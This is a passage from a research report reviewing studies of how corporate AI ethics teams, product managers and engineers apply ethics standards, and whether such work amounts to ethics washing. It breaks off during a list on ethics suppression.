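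Ahlawat and colleagues suggest checking whether such a metric makes a difference by counting how often it crosses a threshold and somebody approves the change anyway. If 40 changes crossed the threshold in a year and managers approved 36 of them, the metric would have had little influence on their decisions. The company would also learn how many products needed attention, the figure missing from the earlier example of 200 launches.

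Measuring a problem is easier than fixing it because measurement rarely conflicts with what the product team wants. A fix may remove a feature, reduce revenue or delay the launch, so the ethics team has to negotiate for it. Measurement still requires some cooperation. One researcher's colleagues would not give the ethics team access to a version of the product that matched what customers used, so the team had to write its own software to collect the outputs.

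The same researcher described preparing to launch a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team considered the ability to handle these a selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. It is unclear from the researcher's account how much of the danger came from the feature that stayed, and therefore whether the compromise made the product much safer.

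Before a major launch, this researcher was told that the team had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. By the definitions used earlier, this is closer to means-ends decoupling than to a rule that everyone ignores, because people carried out the assessment but its findings did not have to affect the product.

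Product teams also liked quick fixes that didn't address the cause of a problem. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other systems. An outsider would count the list as a product change made for ethical reasons, but it is doubtful that it was an improvement.

Not every ethics worker wants the final say. Ahlawat and colleagues found that many saw their role as providing information and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. The researcher with the three-month deadline was frustrated by the compromises but still thought product managers should decide. A rejected recommendation is therefore not always a failure, since it may have been wrong or too expensive for the harm it would have prevented.

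### What persuades product teams, and what it costs

Ethics workers in all four studies found ways to make progress. The evidence that these tactics work comes from the people who used them, and nobody compared similar products made with and without them.

The least controversial tactic is to get involved early. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they reviewed a product while it was still an idea, because their suggestions could influence its direction without threatening a deadline. But they first had to know what product teams were planning. Teams were not formally required to share their plans, so ethics staff learned about them by building relationships, which took time away from testing and fixing products. One manager found that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret even from colleagues who needed to prepare for them.

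Another approach is to present an ethical problem as a fault in the product. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product instead. This works well when the problem also annoys customers, as when a chatbot states falsehoods or insults people, but badly when it affects a small group. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage people to take part in civic life, but the product team objected that so little content would not improve its main metrics.

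Treating ethics as user satisfaction can even favor the wrong choice. At one social media company, executives wanted to show users less civic and political content of every kind to make the platform more entertaining. Staff working on platform integrity had to argue that some news and political content was valuable to society.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that the law was the most effective argument. One product manager said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. But companies then tended to move ethics staff onto legal compliance. One person had worked on transparency and on explaining how systems reach their results until the team's priorities changed. This person felt that the new work served the company and its regulators rather than the people who would use the products.

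Ethics workers also gained influence during crises, such as a scandal in the press or a tense election, when companies let them act quickly and make bigger changes than usual. Some of these gains lasted. One engineer's team built a way to distinguish between types of sensitive content during periods of unrest, and it grew into a broader project. But companies tend to wait until harm has occurred or looks likely to embarrass them, and tools built in a hurry are hard to reuse elsewhere.

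Executive backing helped with almost everything. A sympathetic executive could pay for a new dataset, assign more staff, or take the ethics team's side when a product manager refused a change. But support from one person can disappear when that person leaves or budgets shrink. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that such teams' work could be "wiped out overnight", and some had lost their jobs shortly before or after speaking to the researchers.

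Finally, ethics teams built tools that engineers could use without help. Such tools let a small team reach hundreds of products, but a general tool will miss problems peculiar to one of them. Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, see this as the root of the difficulty, because the technology industry is good at solutions that work on a large scale, while ethical harms depend on very specific contexts. For example, a toolkit might compare error rates for men and women across all of a company's products and never reveal that one product confuses elderly patients.

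### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat and colleagues use the phrase "minimum viable ethics" for what remains when ethics workers can succeed only with recommendations that satisfy a legal requirement, improve the product or respond to a crisis. The phrase adapts "minimum viable product", the software term for a version with just enough features to release. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem creates no legal risk soon and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

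As a result, few people will work on harms to small groups of users, or on harms to society that users do not notice. Work on explaining a system's decisions or giving people more control over it also tends to be neglected, as does the question of whether to build the product at all. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described an ethical problem for which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature rather than improve the model.

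Much of this narrowing happens before a product manager refuses anything. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers scaled down their requests because they expected resistance. Researchers who compared these reduced requests with the results could therefore conclude that the company accepts most of its ethics team's advice.

The word "minimum" may be a little unfair. Privacy and civil rights laws address serious harms, and a chatbot that stops inventing facts is better for nearly everyone who uses it. There is also a reasonable case against letting a few employees impose their views on questions that divide the public. But the usual filter removes recommendations that are expensive and that no regulator, customer or journalist is asking for, not the most disputed ones, and some of the recommendations it removes may be sound.

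These findings fit the earlier predictions from the sociology of organisations. Requirements that were cheap and easy to measure spread through companies, while costly redesigns met resistance. But this match supports the theory less strongly than it appears to, because Ali et al. and Ahlawat et al. both used decoupling to interpret their interviews, and Ali expected to find it before she began. Researchers with a different theory might have paid more attention to technical difficulty or to honest disagreement about what fairness requires.

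### Companies with compulsory review

A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees gave a more encouraging account. Their companies had begun requiring impact assessments at the start of product development. If the assessment showed that a product had a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve it. Ali told Stanford HAI that for a product used in bail or sentencing decisions, for example, the ethics and product teams could together examine whether it might treat some groups unfairly. If it might, the ethics team would stay involved until the product was finished.

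People who had experienced this arrangement usually liked it. They described it as checks and balances that caught problems others would have missed, especially while many colleagues were still learning the subject. Most of the other interviewees had no such process, and some envied the compulsory privacy and security checks that their companies already ran.

They were less sure about checklists. They said a checklist would not fix anything by itself but could alert an expert, who would then talk to the product team properly. Ali warned that a team might tick the steps it was willing to take and ignore those that required hard thinking.

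Ahlawat and colleagues also found companies with formal release procedures that required named people to approve a product at several stages. Some senior executives read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked only its most flattering results. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before release and schedule others for later versions. This gave ethics workers more bargaining power, although they still did not own the product. It is hard to say how much more without knowing how many products these reviews changed. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch, so some of the best results of a review may never become public.

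### What has changed since these interviews

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025. They describe oversight boards drawn from several departments, alongside the specialist jobs and mandatory checklists mentioned earlier. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation of how a model behaves, which partly answers the complaint that ethics work does nothing for a career. The review also cites a rare study that followed the same people over time. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

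More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies support ethics work less than they support building and releasing AI. Several of these studies may describe the same few employers, and some predate the recent changes. Even so, a complaint that appears in about three-quarters of these studies over six years is unlikely to come only from a few disgruntled people.

Watching people at work is another way to check the interviews. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied one technology organisation with a responsible-AI governance team in 2023. They spent about 22 hours in its meetings and working sessions and interviewed five employees. The governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions and prepared training, so a lack of guidance was not the main problem.

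Hardly anyone outside the governance team took much notice. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings the team was invited to. One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed the part about data sources, because it helped with her own task. Another team filled in its risk assessment after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied, which is a clear case of ceremonial compliance.

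Nahar and colleagues observed only one organisation and were not allowed to record what people said. They also missed the informal conversations in which engineers might have discussed ethics differently. But their observations suggest that ethics workers do not exaggerate when they say colleagues ignore them. The interviews may even make the relationship sound closer than it is, because they focus on the product teams that ethics workers managed to reach.

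Ali and colleagues found a hint of the same thing outside their main study. They asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to generalise from, and some of their employers may not have had such a team.

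## What do engineers and product managers do with an ethics standard?

Ethics workers often don't see what happens to a rule after a product team agrees to it. Suppose a company's standard includes the line "test for unfair outcomes before release", and a team is building a feature that suggests the next few words as someone types an email. Everyone on the team thinks the rule is sensible, but they still have to decide how to measure performance, which groups to compare, whose data to use, how large a gap is too large, and who pays for a repair.

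### Five choices inside one rule

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, took real teams through most of these decisions. They interviewed product managers, then ran workshops in which each team planned a test comparing its product's performance across groups. Thirty-three people from ten teams at three technology companies took part, and seven teams finished. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness, so these teams were probably more interested in fairness than most.

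Choosing a measure was easy for speech recognition, but most teams had no standard measure to use. One text-prediction team normally counted how often people accepted a suggestion, but a member objected that usage was not the same as success. The team invented new measures of quality and of how catastrophic a failure was. Several teams that invented measures then could not agree whether to use them or the familiar ones.

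A fraud-detection team argued over which measure to use, and the argument nearly became "a literal fight". One side wanted a strict model that would catch the most fraud, and the other a looser one that would flag fewer clients. The team let its customers, the companies running the money-transfer platforms, define the best measure. Nobody consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag.

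Every team also listed more groups than one test could cover. The teams proposed ranking the groups by how bad the harm seemed, how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how much bad publicity a failure would bring, and how much the group mattered to the business. One participant mentioned British English as something the team could fix quickly. Choosing quick fixes is a reasonable way to plan short-term work, but AI systems don't usually serve speakers of British English badly.

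Getting data was even harder, because company privacy rules often kept teams from collecting users' race or age. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs, but one participant recognized that this would produce data from people who "type like us, talk like us".

Setting a threshold depends on arithmetic that a general rule rarely settles. Suppose the text-prediction team finds that 2% of its suggestions are offensive or useless for one group and 3% for another. The gap is only one percentage point, but the second group gets 50% more bad suggestions. If the team checked 200 suggestions per group, it saw four bad ones for the first group and six for the second, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 3,800 suggestions from each group.

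The number of suggestions needed grows quickly if the team checks combinations of groups. *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio et al.) points out that people belong to overlapping groups, and that checking each group separately can hide harm to, for example, older women of one ethnicity. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so someone has to collect and label about 114,000 suggestions.

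Testing also needs funding. A product manager in the workshops said the team had no budget for extra test data, and a technical manager on another team thought vice-presidents should fund it. The workshops did not cover fixes, which can cost more than tests and may require new training data or changes to a model that another department owns. The product team loses engineers' time, while most of the benefit may go to people who are not its main customers.

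The table follows an invented team through all five choices.

| Choice | What the team decides, and why | How the rule lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | How often people accept suggestions, because the software already records it | Offensive suggestions don't show up |
| Groups | British and American users, because it has data on both | Nobody looks at the dialects the feature handles worst |
| Data | Messages from colleagues who volunteer, because privacy rules forbid using customers' | The test covers people much like the developers |
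| Threshold | Three percentage points, chosen after seeing a gap of two | The product passes |
| Repair | A note in next quarter's plan, because nobody has a budget for it now | The product ships with the gap, and the note competes with new features |

Nobody on this team has refused the rule, and every decision has a respectable reason, but small lapses add up. If a team had an 80% chance of making each of the five choices well, and the choices were independent, it would make all five well only 33% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, since a team that takes care over one choice is likely to take care over the others.

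A rule can also lapse because nobody brings it up again. Madaio and colleagues held two workshops, two to six weeks apart, and encouraged the teams to continue planning in between. By the second workshop, none of the teams had discussed the first one's topics again, although some had other fairness work under way.

### Checklists and the problem of gaming

A central team can try to close some of these gaps with a checklist. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Most of these practitioners had previously dealt with fairness by chance. An engineer might notice something odd and mention it to a nearby colleague. Someone who did this too often became, in one participant's words, an "annoying squeaky wheel".

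Participants thought a formal checklist would help because it would give someone with an ethical concern a reason to speak up. They had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled people. One recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility faults but now hold them back. Similarly, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists. But airline pilots sometimes skipped or combined checklist items that seemed redundant, and missed critical actions as a result.

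Participants also feared that teams would game any fixed target. A product manager whose bonus depends on passing a test has a reason to find the easiest one. The checklist therefore has no thresholds, and each team is expected to discuss possible harms and define its own fairness criteria. This makes the checklist harder to game but leaves the difficult choices to the product team, which is the trade-off Wijen described for sustainability standards. The team must also adapt the list to its product, since a general-purpose checklist can be too vague to use. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines this extra work.

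The 2020 project produced a checklist and a good account of what people wanted from it, but it did not measure whether using the checklist changed a product.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

When a rule leaves this much to judgement, a company may hope that stating its values will improve that judgement. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version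 of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. In one dilemma, 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would copy work to a personal drive and finish it at home, compared with 6 of the 56 who did not see it.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would usually have missed a rise from 50% to 65% in the share choosing the more ethical option. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code added to a general reminder. And a professional code is much vaguer than an instruction to run a particular test.

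One side result suggests examples might work better. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official inspection. None of them said they would build software to evade a test, though some of the other students did. But students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

Interviews from the same period also found goodwill that had little effect on practice. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies. All six called ethics useful, but all answered "no" when asked if their development practices took it into account. The one who worked on a medical system said that strict regulation already settled most questions, so the team thought about ethics even less. That need not be a bad result if the regulations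 are good.

More recent evidence, from surveys and interviews rather than an experiment, suggests the same. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked their conclusions with four industry experts. Most survey respondents felt highly responsible for the ethical effects of their software, but the most common rating for their employers' methods of developing AI responsibly was only 3 out of 5.

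Two-thirds of the respondents called collaboration between disciplines important or extremely critical. Yet about 30% never worked with non-technical experts, such as lawyers or ethicists, on AI projects, and only about 4% always did. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online forums, and about half of the respondents worked in software development without specializing in AI, so the percentages may not apply to AI companies. Respondents can also easily claim a sense of responsibility in a survey. But if the figures are roughly right, many developers who want ethical advice don't work with anyone whose job is to give it.

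### What product managers report

The product manager is often the person best placed to arrange that meeting. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied how product managers handle generative AI. They interviewed 25 in the United States, mostly in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in several countries who worked in product management. Google funded the research. Participants could qualify by building generative AI into a product or just by using it at work, so the survey covers much more than AI developers. Only about half of the survey respondents called themselves product managers, and another quarter worked in product marketing.

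The most common complaint, from 77% of respondents, was not knowing what "responsibility" looks like in practice. Smaller shares complained of too few resources or tools (46%), too little training (39%) and a lack of incentives (37%). The 77% figure should be treated with some caution, because 27% ticked "none" when asked about challenges. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so either at least a dozen people ticked both or one of the figures is wrong.

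About 80% said they had taken at least one responsible step. The popular ones were things a person could do alone:

| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30% |
| Auditing a generative AI tool | 25% |
| Adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave | 14% |

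People were more likely to report each practice if they also said their employer had committed leaders, responsible-AI principles or a policy on generative AI. The largest association was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice up to 14 times more likely, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, this odds ratio would imply that about 43% of people with one did, a rate between eight and nine times as high.

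That is still a big difference, and it seems to conflict with McNamara and colleagues' result. The two are compatible if a company policy usually comes with staff, tools and a manager who asks about the results, while a code on a web page comes with none of these. The survey can't show that the policy caused the testing. A company that already tests its models may write a policy to describe what it does, and respondents who care about the subject may be more likely to know a policy exists.

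The pattern was less uniform for incentives, which were associated with bias tests, audits and adversarial testing but had no clear association with protecting privacy or documenting a system. The first three need money and other people's time. A product manager can read a supplier's terms of service without anyone's approval, but needs a budget to run the fairness test described earlier, which requires thousands of labelled suggestions.

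Ethics workers usually describe product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a recommendation goes ahead. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior management has set. Both descriptions may be accurate. A product manager can let a test lapse by giving the engineers other work, but may be unable to postpone a launch that an executive has announced. Product managers also have an obvious reason to say that their superiors make the decisions, and Smith and colleagues did not observe anyone at work.

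### Someone else's responsibility

Some product managers did nothing because they assumed another team had dealt with the matter. One of them, whom the researchers call Peter, said a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool already. Smith and colleagues heard this mostly at larger, more specialised organisations. The existence of a central ethics team can persuade product managers that the work is being done, while the ethics team may think the product managers are doing it.

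The way engineers build software gives them another reason to look elsewhere. A modern product combines many modules, which are pieces of code or trained models that other people made. Widder and Nafus (2022) argue in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that this explains much of the trouble with ethics guidelines. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities, who often did not see the questions in such guidelines as theirs to answer. The engineers took responsibility for the component they controlled, but felt less responsible for the data and models it came from or for what customers later did with it.

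The text-prediction feature shows how this can happen. A supplier trains the language model, one team adapts it to email, and another builds the screen that shows the suggestions. If the feature writes worse suggestions for one dialect, the screen's designers can blame the model. The team that adapted it can say it never saw the training data, and the supplier can say it didn't know anyone would use the model for email. Each statement may be true. Widder, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compares this to Nike's early response to sweatshops, when the company denied responsibility because a subcontractor ran the factories.

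Dividing work into modules makes it reasonable, as well as convenient, for people not to know about the parts others built. An engineer who uses a closed model often cannot inspect its training data, and some product managers complained about this in interviews with Smith and colleagues. When several companies are involved, poor records make it hard to find where a fault began, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that sharing responsibility among teams within one organisation can have the same effect.

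A standard addressed to "the product team" does little about this, because it doesn't specify which team must test the finished combination. Every team could meet its own obligations without anyone testing the complete product, so "decoupling" isn't quite the right name for this gap either.

### When people understand the same principle differently

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, users and technical problems, and that this experience changes how they understand the principle. They reject the view, assumed so far in this report, that the principle stays fixed while practice falls short of it.

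The study draws on interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026, with 14 people who designed, studied or governed AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. They included investigators, researchers, charity workers and commercial developers. Most people in this field are committed to reducing exploitation, so if they still disagree about responsible conduct, indifference and the pursuit of profit are less likely to fully explain why.

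They disagreed most clearly about privacy. One interviewee, N, worked on a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. Because an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, the chatbot has no accounts, resets after two hours without activity and includes a quick-exit button. Another, E, gathered intelligence from the dark web and was willing to use any personal data that might reveal exploitation. E applied privacy law only to keeping that data secure. Both could honestly sign a standard that required them to "protect privacy", even though N wanted to make vulnerable people harder to trace and E wanted to find them.

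Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which an ethical concern can disappear. People may not notice it. One investigator, A, combined visa categories, travel histories and addresses to find suspicious patterns, but had almost nothing to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling. People may also notice a concern but judge that something else matters more, as E did with privacy.

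Others reach a judgement but cannot act on it, or leave the action to someone else. D wanted to spend time with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but D's fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts. L, a developer, thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied a technology, an attitude Widder and Nafus had found among engineers. Finally, a concern can influence a design and then fade because nobody adopts the tool or the staff who maintained it leave.

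This account explains some failures better than decoupling does. A barely recognised profiling as an issue, so A was not ignoring a rule about it. The same can happen in the fairness test when a team chooses groups from its own experience and never thinks of the people it serves worst. An auditor who compared the rule with the team's work would find full compliance. The decoupling explanation also requires that someone can say what compliance would look like, but N and E would give different answers.

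Do-Ngoc and Carmel also point out that some ethical decisions look purely technical. B's team was building a screening tool for workers and considered storing photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided that photographs could put workers at too much risk and left them out. A reviewer looking at the finished tool would have no reason to notice that decision. Researchers who look only for visible changes after an ethics review will miss such successes.

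Their account is less useful where a rule is definite. Nahar and colleagues watched a data scientist skip the fairness section of a template, an omission the data scientist could recognise under any understanding of fairness. Another team filled in its risk assessment afterwards to satisfy clients, which a difference in interpretation doesn't explain either. Decoupling explains both cases more simply, and also explains why an organisation would keep a form that people treat this way. D's case is closer to decoupling too, because D knew what responsible work required but lacked the means to do it.

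Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not study central ethics teams, watch anyone build a system, or interview survivors of trafficking. Their four points are also broad enough to fit almost any failure, so the scheme is better for describing a lapse than for predicting one.

It does matter in practice to a central team, which might otherwise respond to every lapse with stricter enforcement. Enforcement could get the data scientist to complete the fairness section, but it would not help A to recognise profiling. For cases like A's, Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend involving affected people while developers are still defining the problem. They also want developers to record rejected options, which would let a reviewer see why B's tool has no photographs.

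## Is the gap a case of ethics washing?

People can fall short of a principle innocently, by misunderstanding it, but many critics of technology companies suspect a less innocent cause. They accuse the companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or structures to look responsible or avoid regulation without accepting constraints. If the critics are right, executives are getting what they wanted from a standard even though engineers ignore it.

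### How the charge developed

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, made an early version of the charge and credited the term "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave that May. Wagner was writing about policymakers as much as companies. He argued that governments which could not or would not regulate technology were turning to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. His corporate example was Google DeepMind, which had received health data on 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the data sharing.

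Wagner also criticised the European Commission for planning to base voluntary ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead of simply calling on companies to respect those rights. People cannot enforce a right in court if it exists only in a guideline.

He proposed six tests for telling serious ethics work from the other kind:

- Outsiders take part early and regularly.
- An independent external body can oversee the work.
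- The organisation explains how and why it made its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
- Ethics does not replace fundamental rights.
- The organisation states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

A central ethics team that answers only to its own executives would fail the second test. But a company could pass all six without making a safer product, because the tests cover only how it makes decisions.

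The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, made the charge of ethics washing. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or industry lobby groups, and only four were experts in ethics. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included scoring citizens and automatically identifying people by their faces. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

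In his March slides, *AI at the service of society*, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He told Klöver and Fanta that companies join ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws. Yet he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

Metzinger also accused companies of funding university research to create an illusion of action, as Times Higher Education reported in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). In the essay collection *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) extend this criticism. They see ethics as a commodity that companies use to gain legitimacy and win over critics. Day (2022), summarising an article also called *Economies of Virtue*, quotes its description of ethics as "a form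 of capital" external to the organisation.

A company can acquire this capital by, for example, funding a research centre and then using the centre's reputation to reassure customers and regulators. As in Meyer and Rowan's theory, the company gains legitimacy whether or not anyone builds products differently. Nobody has to lie, since the researchers may do honest work with the money.

### Three claims in one charge

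In the opening article of *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a journal, Ben Green defines ethics washing as using ethical language "to defuse criticism and resist government regulation, without committing to ethical behavior". This definition combines three claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others:

1. Companies intend to deceive.
2. Their ethics work delays regulation.
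3. Their ethics work changes nothing.

To prove the first claim, a critic would need evidence of what executives believed, such as an internal memo describing an ethics review as publicity. The clearest case would be a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, which *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists as a type of deception. Google and Microsoft have far more than a pledge, so a critic would have to show that their executives do not want their ethics structures to work.

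The deletion of the EU's red lines is weak evidence of deceit. Industry members argued against binding limits, which is different from promising to respect limits and secretly ignoring them. Companies also did not make all the cuts. The group dropped a section on long-term risks after two of its academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. Crilly and colleagues found deliberate gaps at some companies and unplanned ones at others, so critics probably have to establish intent one company at a time.

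The third claim is the easiest to refute, because a single improved product would disprove it. Ethics workers have described several partial successes. A careful critic would say instead that ethics work changes too little to justify the credit companies take for it. Companies publish hardly any figures that could show whether that is true.

### Bietti's reply and the argument from sincerity

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, thinks some critics make the opposite mistake of "ethics bashing", which means treating moral philosophy as if it were no more than what companies do in its name. Some present law as the alternative to ethics, for example, but Bietti replies that people make moral judgements whenever they write or interpret a law. Critics who call a company's ethics board a sham are also making a moral argument, and without ethics they would struggle to explain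 what is wrong with a sham.

This is mainly a defence of moral reasoning, and she is much harder on corporate ethics teams. In the longer version of her article in *Technology Ethics in Action*, she calls many in-house efforts a façade, though she says there are "no doubt exceptions". One of her examples is facial recognition software that identifies white people more accurately than Black people. An in-house ethicist can ask engineers to correct the difference. But more accurate software could still harm Black people if police use it, so someone also has to ask whether police should have it. An ethicist whose employer rules out that question can do only part of the job. Critics can find the exceptions only by checking what each team may question and what happens when it objects, so they have good reason not to dismiss every team in advance.

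Another reply is that many ethics workers are sincere and sometimes succeed. The interviews support this, and Wagner agrees that many people who promote ethical approaches think hard about them. Their successes are evidence against the claim that ethics work changes nothing, but their sincerity only partly rebuts the claim about deception, because the executives who hired them may have had other motives.

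Executives who care mostly about appearances may even prefer sincere staff, since other people, including colleagues, are more likely to trust them. In *The Internal Effects of Corporate 'Tech Ethics'*, Kim (2025) draws on interviews with 32 technology professionals at large US companies to argue that companies use "tech ethics" to influence how employees judge their employer as well as to regain public trust. Technology workers lack the established professional ethics of older professions, so a company's own programme becomes a main source of formal guidance.

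### How honest work can delay a law

Ethics teams could delay regulation even if they are sincere. Legislators may be less interested in a new law if they think the industry is already dealing with the problem, and a competent, honest team may reassure them more than an obvious sham would.

Bietti calls this effect a "legitimacy buffer". Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. She accepts that it may make decisions about posts more transparent, but she thinks it also protects Facebook from courts and legislators, and draws attention away from the algorithms that determine what people see.

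Voluntary ethics work could increase total harm if it delays a law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a type of product causes 100 serious harms a year when nobody intervenes. Voluntary ethics work would prevent 20 of them, and a law would prevent 80. If the ethics work leads legislators to wait two years, 160 harms occur in that time instead of 40. The ethics workers prevent 40 harms over those two years, but the public suffers 120 more than it would have under the law.

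In *Does private regulation preempt public regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) tested experimentally whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for environmental regulation. They gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

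If the same is true of AI, one company's ethics team would do little to hold off a law, but similar teams at every large developer could do much more. The comparison is uncertain because the experiments measured attitudes rather than effects on legislation. Some people may also trust AI companies less than they would trust the companies in the experiments.

Delay is not always harmful. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical model of companies, activists and regulators, also implies that the option of self-regulation leads to delays but saves administrative costs. If voluntary measures prevented 75 of the 100 harms in the invented example, waiting for the law might be reasonable.

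In one documented case, work on ethics guidelines delayed work on regulation. The EU expert group had to write the guidelines and recommend how to regulate AI, and Klöver and Fanta report that it interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would be late. This suited the industry, but the immediate cause was a tight timetable. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, since the EU adopted its binding AI Act in 2024, but it is unclear whether the Act would have come sooner without them. An ethics body can also support regulation. The ethics board at Axon, which sells equipment to police, recognised the need for public oversight of facial recognition.

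### A study of OpenAI's language

If companies use ethical language as cover, that language should be easy to find in what they publish. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked for it in 424 articles on OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025, and in 180 research publications. They counted words related to 75 concepts, used software to group similar phrases, and read the documents that mentioned ethics.

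Only 16 of the OpenAI web articles (3.8%) used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it just once. In 2024, "ethics" appeared seven times on the website, compared with 386 times for "risk" and 687 for "safe" or "safety". The article that used "ethics" most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer whose job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. It was more common in the research publications, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors.

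Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They think this favours staff who work on technical risk and compliance over people who study effects on society. They also conclude that their results identify "significant ethics washing", which goes further than the evidence, because a company could test all its products for unfair treatment and call this safety work. Ethics washing means using ethical language as a disguise, so the term fits poorly for a company that hardly ever mentions ethics, unless the word "safety" now serves as the disguise. To find out, researchers would have to compare OpenAI's promises with what its staff did, which Wilfley and colleagues recommend for future work.

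Word counts can also mislead. Wilfley and colleagues noticed that mentions of "policy" jumped to 143 in 2017 mostly because reinforcement learning uses the word to mean a system's rule for choosing actions. But their yearly figures are totals, so they would also rise if OpenAI published more.

### When oversight loses force under competition

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, offers an explanation that can hold even if a company's commitments are sincere. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to describe ethical oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions, because authority, timing or priorities have shifted against it. Someone investigating ethics suppression would ask whether a company's reviewers can still change a decision when a rival is about to release a similar product, rather than whether the company means what it says, as they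 would for ethics washing.

Frimpong describes five ways in which reviewers lose influence:

- They can give advice but lack the power to challenge a decision.
- Faster development leaves less time for discussion and testing.
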